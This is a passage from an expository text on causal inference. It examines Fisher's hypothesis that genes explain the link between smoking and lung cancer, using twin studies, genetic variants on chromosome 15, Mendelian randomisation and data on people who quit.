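Such a probability depends heavily on what investigators believe beforehand. Suppose they are 95% sure that confounding changes the risk ratio by less than a factor of two in either direction, and their uncertainty follows a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale. Before seeing the data, they would give confounding alone a 40% chance of producing a ratio of 1.089 or more, and about one chance in 100 billion of producing 10.73 or more. If they allow for a factor of five instead of two, the first probability rises only to 46%, but the second rises to about 0.2%. Investigators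 can't tell from data on smoking and cancer alone which of these beliefs is better founded, so they have to look at how strongly possible confounders, such as genes, are associated with both.

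## Testing the genetic explanation of smoking and lung cancer

In 1957 Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics and a former professor of genetics at Cambridge, suggested that people's genes might influence both whether they smoke and whether they develop lung cancer. He thought geneticists could investigate this, and over the following decades researchers tested it using death records, twin studies and eventually DNA.

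### The evidence Fisher was answering

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. The British Medical Journal's *Cigarettes and Cancer* (1950), an editorial, lists the suspects of the time as tarred roads, exhaust fumes, respiratory infections, certain occupations and tobacco, and calls smoking the likeliest. It accompanied a study by Doll and Hill (1950), who compared the smoking habits of hospital patients with lung cancer and patients with other diseases. These are their counts for men who smoked, grouped by the most cigarettes they had smoked per day:

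| Cigarettes per day | Lung cancer | Other diseases | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 24 | 38 | 0.6 |
| 5–14 | 208 | 242 | 0.9 |
| 15–24 | 196 | 201 | 1.0 |
| 25–49 | 174 | 118 | 1.5 |
| 50 or more | 45 | 23 | 2.0 |

A study that starts with people who are already ill relies on their memories and needs a suitable comparison group. Cohort studies avoid both problems by recording smoking habits first and then tracking deaths. In Hammond and Horn's cohort, smokers had nearly 11 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers.

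Fisher accepted that the early results made a good case for further research, but objected to publicity that treated the matter as settled. In letters to the British Medical Journal, which he reprinted in the pamphlet *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (1959), he offered two other explanations for the link between smoking and lung cancer. A pre-cancerous condition with chronic inflammation might make people want to smoke, or a person's genotype might influence both smoking and cancer. The second idea became known as the constitutional hypothesis. Fisher was a paid consultant to the tobacco industry, but this has no bearing on whether his arguments were correct.

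Fisher's opponents pointed out that heavy smokers got more lung cancer than light smokers, and that people who had quit got less than those who continued. Fisher replied that these facts were only the main association in another form, because any theory that explained it should also explain them. This is a fair point about the table above, because if a gene increased both the craving for cigarettes and the risk of cancer, carriers would be most common among the heaviest smokers, who would then have the most cancer even if cigarettes were harmless.

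### What Fisher's twins showed

In *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958), Fisher tested whether genes influence smoking by comparing identical twins, who inherit the same genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. His data on male twins came from the German geneticist Otmar von Verschuer. Among 51 identical pairs, 33 had the same smoking habits, 6 differed slightly and 12 (24%) differed clearly, as when one twin smoked cigarettes and the other didn't smoke. Among 31 fraternal pairs, 11 had the same habits and 16 (52%) differed clearly. Chance would produce a gap this large between such small groups only about once in 100 times.

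A writer in the *New Scientist* objected that identical twins might copy each other more than fraternal twins do. Fisher answered in *Cancer and Smoking* (1958) with data on female twins from the psychiatrist Eliot Slater, some of whom had grown up apart:

| Pairs | Alike in smoking | Unlike | Share unlike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraternal | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Identical | 44 | 9 | 17% |
| Identical, separated at or soon after birth | 23 | 4 | 15% |
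| Identical, brought up together | 21 | 5 | 19% |

The separated twins were at least as alike in their smoking habits as the twins raised together, so imitation is unlikely to explain the German results. The samples were small, but later twin studies confirmed Fisher's claim that genes influence smoking.

A confounder needs an arrow to smoking and another to cancer. Fisher's twin data provide evidence only for the first, because they don't record whether any of the twins had cancer. For the second, he relied on general knowledge, such as the differences in cancer rates between strains of mice and the link between blood group A and stomach cancer. But different genes might affect smoking and lung cancer. If those genes were inherited independently, there would be no open path between smoking and cancer, and therefore no spurious association. Even if the same gene affected both, the twin data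 don't show whether its effects are strong enough to explain the observed association.

Fisher also argued from Doll and Hill's own patients. Among the men, 62% of smokers with lung cancer said they inhaled, compared with 68% of smokers with other diseases. After allowing for the number of cigarettes smoked, Fisher calculated that about 445 of the cancer patients should have been inhalers if inhaling made no difference, but only 399 were. He remarked that anyone who took the association between smoking and cancer as causal should also believe that inhaling protects the lungs.

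Inhalers had roughly three-quarters of the odds of lung cancer that non-inhalers had, which was a puzzle for a theory in which smoke causes cancer by touching the airways. But the association is weak and relies on patients' descriptions of how they smoke. Misreporting or a modest confounder could produce it much more easily than a tenfold difference. The genetic theory doesn't predict the result either, unless the genes that cause cancer also discourage inhaling. In the same data, men who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day had higher odds of lung cancer than those who smoked fewer than five, by a factor of about 3.2 among inhalers and 2.5 among non-inhalers.

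Fisher also thought it odd that pipe and cigar smokers got much less lung cancer than cigarette smokers. But in northern Sweden, where pipes were as common as cigarettes, Damber and Larsson found similar relative risks for pipe and cigarette smokers in a study of 579 men with lung cancer (*Smoking and lung cancer with special regard to type of smoking*, 1986).

### A rise too fast for genes

Recorded lung cancer deaths rose 15-fold between 1922 and 1947, a period of about one generation. Part of the rise came from better diagnosis and a larger, older population, but the death rate among men aged 45 and over also rose about sixfold between the 1920s and the early 1940s. A population's genes can't change nearly enough in that time to explain such an increase. In the invented population of 10,000, where 30% carry the gene and carriers have ten times the risk of non-carriers, the overall risk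 would be only 2.7 times as high if everyone carried it.

Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2016), in *Causation, mediation and explanation*, conclude that the time trends effectively refuted Fisher's hypothesis. Fisher had already replied to this argument in 1957. He agreed that genes couldn't explain the rise in lung cancer and said he had never expected them to, because the difference in lung cancer rates between smokers and non-smokers might have one cause and the rise another. He added that smoking couldn't explain the rise either, since smoking had increased much more among women in the previous 50 years, while lung cancer had increased faster among men.

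The first part of the reply is logically sound. The trend shows that something other than genes causes most lung cancer, but it doesn't identify smoking as the cause. Doll and Hill called such parallel changes over time only suggestive. Fisher's theory, however, then requires an unknown environmental cause for the rise as well as an unknown gene for the association, while smoking could explain both. The argument about women is weaker. Smoking takes decades to cause cancer, and women had taken it up more recently, so most of the effects had not yet appeared in the 1950s. Lung cancer among women rose steeply in the following decades.

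### Identical twins who differ in smoking

Identical twins can provide a more direct test when one smokes and the other doesn't. They inherited the same genes, so no inherited gene can explain why the smoker is more likely to get lung cancer. The comparison accounts for all these genes together, even if researchers don't know which ones matter. This is important because the E-value is less informative about many variants acting together than about a single gene. The twins have usually shared an upbringing too. If smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, both twins should be equally likely to develop it.

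The first results seemed to favour Fisher. Kaprio and Koskenvuo (1990), in *Cigarette Smoking As a Cause of Lung Cancer and Coronary Heart Disease*, describe a Danish study of 1,584 pairs that found no overall difference in mortality between smoking and non-smoking twins, and early Swedish reports that found little difference. They suggest that the studies had too few pairs, too little smoking and too short a follow-up. In the Swedish pairs of identical male twins, the smokers averaged only 7.3 cigarettes a day. After 21 years of follow-up, the smoker had been the first or only twin to die in 35 of these pairs and the non-smoker in 22.

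For their own study, Kaprio and Koskenvuo sent a questionnaire to Finnish twins in 1975. They identified 2,488 pairs in which only one twin had been a regular smoker, including 314 identical pairs in which that twin still smoked. Over the next 12 years, the smoker was the first or only twin to die in 13 of the identical male pairs with a current smoker, and the non-smoker was in one. Most of these deaths were not from lung cancer. In the combined Finnish and Swedish data, the smoker died of lung cancer first or alone in six identical pairs, and the non-smoker did in none. For fraternal pairs, the figures were 21 and 2. If smoking were harmless, a six-to-nothing split in either direction would occur about 3% of the time, so the identical pairs alone were suggestive rather than conclusive.

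The larger study that followed is much more convincing. Hjelmborg, Korhonen and colleagues, in *Lung cancer, genetic predisposition and smoking*, combined twin registries from Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. They had data on 115,407 twins and recorded 1,508 lung cancers. On average, people who developed the disease had reported their smoking 21 years earlier, which makes it unlikely that early cancer had caused them to smoke. In pairs where one twin had smoked and the other never had, the results were:

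| Pairs | Only the smoker got lung cancer | Only the never-smoker did | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, ever-smoker and never-smoker | 35 | 5 | 5.4 (2.1–14.0) |
| Fraternal, ever-smoker and never-smoker | 145 | 28 | 5.0 (3.2–7.9) |
| Identical, current smoker and never-smoker | 31 | 4 | 6.0 (2.1–17.3) |
| Fraternal, current smoker and never-smoker | 124 | 20 | 5.9 (3.5–9.8) |

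The hazard ratio compares the rate of lung cancer in smokers with the rate in their twins. If genes explained the association, the ratio would be close to 1 in identical pairs and larger in fraternal pairs, where the smoker could carry a gene that the other twin lacked. The ratio was about the same in both types of pair.

The counts that Hjelmborg and colleagues report allow a second test, using the twins who never smoked. If Fisher's theory is right, a never-smoker whose identical twin smokes should get lung cancer about as often as a smoker does, because the twins have the same genes.

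| Group | Lung cancers, identical twins | Lung cancers, fraternal twins |
|---|---|---|
| Never-smokers whose twin never smoked | 45 of 15,742 (0.3%) | 59 of 21,536 (0.3%) |
| Never-smokers whose twin smoked | 5 of 3,274 (0.2%) | 28 of 8,350 (0.3%) |
| Smokers whose twin never smoked | 35 of 3,274 (1.1%) | 145 of 8,350 (1.7%) |
| Smokers whose twin smoked | 390 of 16,606 (2.3%) | 583 of 24,058 (2.4%) |

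Never-smokers had about the same low rate whether or not their twin smoked. These percentages don't adjust for age or length of follow-up, and one figure is based on only five cases, but there is no sign that smokers' twins have inherited a high risk of lung cancer. Smokers whose twin also smoked had the highest rate, perhaps because they smoked more or because some families have both more smoking and more inherited risk.

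The design can't rule out non-genetic differences between twins. Identical twins who smoke have about 0.2 years less schooling than twins who never smoked, according to *Smoking remains associated with education after controlling for social background*, which combines 18 groups of twins. In the Finnish study, the male smokers also exercised less than their identical twins and had four or five more alcoholic drinks a month. A non-genetic confounder would have to be far more important than any of these to produce a fivefold difference in lung cancer. Hjelmborg and colleagues also lacked full data on how much people smoked, and they used the earliest answer from people who answered several questionnaires. If some never-smokers took up smoking later, or some smokers soon quit, the true effect of continued smoking would be larger than the hazard ratio suggests.

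### The variants on chromosome 15

In 2008 geneticists found something close to what Fisher had proposed. They compared hundreds of thousands of DNA variants between people with and without lung cancer, and found a strong association in a region of chromosome 15 called 15q25. According to *Bridging the clinical gaps*, one study began with 1,154 patients and 1,137 people without the disease, then confirmed the association in two further samples. The region contains genes for the receptors that nicotine binds to. Each copy of a risk variant multiplies the odds of lung cancer by about 1.3, and the same variants are associated with heavier smoking and nicotine dependence.

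This could happen in two ways. The variants might lead to cancer only by making people smoke more, so that the causal graph is a chain, variant → smoking → cancer. Or they might also affect the lungs by another route, and only then would they confound smoking and cancer.

*Chromosome 15q25 (CHRNA3-CHRNA5) Variation Impacts Indirectly on Lung Cancer Risk* (Wang, Broderick and colleagues, 2011) argues for the chain from gene to smoking to lung cancer. The researchers studied 4,343 British lung cancer patients and 1,479 healthy people. Among smokers, each copy of one risk variant multiplied the odds of lung cancer by 1.43, and patients smoked about one more cigarette a day for each copy they carried. The researchers then pooled six studies of people who had never smoked, with 2,405 patients and 7,622 others. Among them, the odds ratio was 1.09, with a 95% interval from 0.94 to 1.28, so the researchers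 found no clear effect.

In 2012 Tyler VanderWeele and colleagues used data from four case-control studies to estimate how much of the variants' effect on lung cancer passes through the number of cigarettes smoked per day. They found that a sizeable part did not, and concluded that Fisher had been at least partially right. A narrower study, *Role of Nicotine Dependence*, compared 661 patients who had one type of lung cancer with 1,347 other people, all with a history of smoking. It attributes only about 15% of the link between the variants and the disease to nicotine dependence.

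In the Harvard School of Public Health's *New research explores role of genetics in smoking and lung cancer*, VanderWeele suggests that carriers extract more nicotine and carcinogens from each cigarette. If so, the effect still comes from tobacco smoke, but counting cigarettes doesn't capture it. Pearce and Vandenbroucke similarly object that total exposure depends on how long someone has smoked and how deeply they inhale, as well as how many cigarettes they smoke a day. If smoking is measured poorly, part of the gene's effect through smoking will look like a direct effect.

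This objection seems right, but the hypothesis that smoking is harmless fails on either interpretation. If smoking were harmless and a gene caused the cancer, carriers would have a higher risk whether or not they smoked, as they do in the invented population. The real variants have a clear effect only in smokers, which is hard to explain unless smoking contributes to the disease.

The variants also fail the other requirement for a confounder, an association with smoking, at least when people who have smoked are compared with people who haven't. Among the healthy people Wang and colleagues studied, the risk version made up 36% of the copies of the gene in smokers and 37% in never-smokers. Cornfield's inequality implies that a gene can explain a tenfold association by itself only if it is at least ten times as common among smokers as among never-smokers. The risk version seems to influence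 how much smokers smoke rather than whether people start.

### Using genes as a substitute for a coin toss

A gene that affects smoking can also help researchers estimate the effect of smoking on cancer. Which of a parent's two copies of a gene a child inherits is a matter of chance, so carriers and non-carriers with similar ancestry should be alike, on average, in everything that the gene doesn't affect. The gene works rather like a coin toss that pushes some people towards smoking more. Researchers call this Mendelian randomisation, and call the gene an instrument. It requires three assumptions:

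- the variant is associated with smoking;
- the variant is not associated with anything that confounds smoking and cancer;
- the variant affects cancer only through smoking.

In a linear model, the effect of smoking is then the variant's association with cancer divided by its effect on smoking. Suppose the variant raises smoking by 0.1 units and smoking has an effect of 0.4 on cancer. The variant's association with cancer is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, and dividing by 0.1 recovers the effect of 0.4. A hidden confounder of smoking and cancer doesn't bias this estimate, because it isn't associated with the variant.

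The method fails if the variant also affects cancer directly. Suppose smoking is harmless, but the variant has a direct effect of 0.04. The association with cancer is again 0.04, so researchers would again report that smoking has an effect of 0.4. A direct effect of the variant can also hide a real effect of smoking. If smoking has an effect of 0.4 and the variant has a direct effect of −0.04, the two routes from the variant to cancer cancel exactly and the estimate is zero. The full graph is then unfaithful, as in the contraceptive pill example.

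Each copy of the 15q25 variant adds about one cigarette a day and multiplies the odds of lung cancer by about 1.3. If the variant acted only through the number of cigarettes, and every extra daily cigarette multiplied the odds by the same amount, smoking 20 a day would multiply them by 1.3²⁰, or about 190. The observed figure is closer to ten, which implies a factor of only about 1.12 per cigarette. Wang and colleagues calculate that the extra cigarettes are enough to explain the variants' effect, but they are not enough on the simple assumption that each one multiplies the odds equally.

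If carriers take in more smoke from each cigarette, the variants still affect cancer only through smoking. They can then help show that smoking causes cancer, but not how much harm each cigarette does. If the variants also damage the lungs by a route unrelated to smoke, they aren't valid instruments. Never-smokers provide a check, since a variant that acts only through a person's own smoking should have no effect on them. The 15q25 variants have no clear association with lung cancer in never-smokers, although the interval is compatible with an increase of up to 28% in the odds per copy. Hjelmborg and colleagues note that variants near the genes TERT and CLPTM1L on chromosome 5 are associated with lung cancer in non-smokers too, so those variants fail the check.

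### Evidence from people who quit

Researchers can't assign people to smoke, but they can randomly offer some smokers help or advice to quit. If smoking causes lung cancer, the group with more quitters should eventually have fewer cases.

Trials that offer smokers help to quit can easily miss an effect on lung cancer, because most smokers who receive help don't quit, and some of the others quit without it. In the Nordic twin data, the risk of lung cancer before the age of 80 was 5.7% for current smokers and 2.0% for former smokers. If the whole difference is causal, and 20% of smokers quit for good when offered help, compared with 5% otherwise, the expected risks are about 5.0% with the offer and 5.5% without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need to follow about 25,000 people in each group to the age of 80. With 3,000 in each group, the chance would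 be only about 16%. These trials are usually far too small to detect such a difference reliably, so finding no clear reduction in lung cancer is very weak evidence that smoking is harmless.

Comparing the people who quit with those who didn't would lose the benefit of randomisation, because quitters might differ genetically from other smokers. The help with quitting must also affect lung cancer only through smoking. A programme that moved people away from hazardous jobs as well would be the kind of "fat hand" intervention that Scheines warns about, because it could affect lung cancer without changing smoking.

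Researchers have therefore relied mostly on observing people who quit on their own. In the Swedish study by Damber and Larsson, the relative risk for former smokers gradually fell from five years after they stopped. Fisher could say that people with fewer cancer-causing genes find it easier to quit, which would explain why former smokers have a lower risk than current smokers. But people's genes don't change after they quit, so to explain why the risk depends on how long ago they stopped, he would also have to suppose that people who quit earlier had fewer of these genes. Kaprio and Koskenvuo point out, however, that some people quit because they already feel ill. This can make the risk soon after quitting look too high and contribute to the later fall. The pattern is better evidence than Fisher acknowledged, but weaker than the comparison of identical twins.

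### How much genes could explain

Fisher was right that genes also influence lung cancer. *Systematic review of the relationship between family history and lung cancer risk* (Matakidou, Eisen and Houlston, 2005) found that people with an affected relative had 1.84 times the usual risk. Among people who had never smoked, the figure was 1.51. Some of this increase must come from a shared environment, because people whose spouse had lung cancer also had a higher risk, 1.58 times the usual. A later review, *Targeting lung cancer screening to individuals at greatest risk* (Lebrett, Crosbie and colleagues, 2021), reports a similar effect of family history from a pooled analysis of more than 24,000 cases, 1.51 times the usual risk after adjustment for smoking.

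These modest ratios don't rule out a gene with a large effect. *Genetic predisposition to lung cancer* (Law, 1990) explains that family history understates a gene's effect because many patients don't carry the gene, many relatives of carriers don't either, and some people in the comparison group do. Even if carriers had a very high risk, patients' relatives would usually have only 1.5 to 3 times the normal risk.

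Studies of twins who both smoked have had mixed results. *Genetic component of lung cancer*, a study of American twins, followed 47 smokers whose identical twins had also smoked and had died of lung cancer. None of the 47 died of it, but follow-up totalled only 300 person-years, and the result was compatible with up to four times the expected rate. Using many more twins, Hjelmborg and colleagues estimate that genes account for about 37% of the variation in susceptibility among people who have smoked (95% interval 25% to 49%). This figure concerns why some smokers get lung cancer and others don't, so it could be high even if every smoker's risk would have been tiny without cigarettes.

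Genes that increase lung cancer by making people smoke don't confound the association either, because in the graph gene → smoking → cancer, the gene affects cancer only through smoking. Hjelmborg and colleagues cite an estimate that genetic influences on smoking account for 24% of the heritability of lung cancer. Fisher's explanation requires a gene that affects smoking and also affects cancer by another route.

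Researchers can now check many variants together by adding up their effects in a polygenic score. *Association of smoking and polygenic risk with the incidence of lung cancer* divided about 346,000 people into groups of low, intermediate and high genetic risk. The high-risk fifth developed lung cancer at 1.73 times the rate of the low-risk fifth. Adjusting for whether people smoked left the ratio at 1.73, which suggests that the score was largely unrelated to smoking. Even if every smoker had been in the high-risk group and every non-smoker in the low-risk group, this difference in genetic risk could have produced a spurious ratio of only 1.73 between smokers' and non-smokers' lung cancer rates.

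Such scores include only the variants that researchers have discovered, whereas identical twins also share the undiscovered ones. The Nordic data therefore give the best estimate of how much of the difference in risk Fisher's explanation could still account for. Current smokers had a 5.7% risk of lung cancer before the age of 80 and never-smokers a 0.6% risk, a difference of 5.1 percentage points and a ratio of 9.5. Among identical twins, current smokers had 6.0 times the rate of their never-smoking twins. If smoking multiplies the risk of all current smokers by 6.0, their risk would have been 5.7% / 6.0, or about 0.95%, had they never smoked. On that assumption, smoking accounts for 4.75 of the 5.1 points, or 93% of the difference. The remaining 0.35 points could come from genes or upbringing, or could arise because smokers with non-smoking twins may smoke less than other smokers.

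This calculation is approximate because it treats a ratio of rates as a ratio of risks and applies it to smokers in general. The estimate for identical twins is also imprecise, but even at the lower end of its 95% interval, smoking multiplies the risk by 2.1. In that case, smokers would have had a 2.7% risk without cigarettes, and smoking would still account for about 3.0 of the 5.1 points, or 59%.
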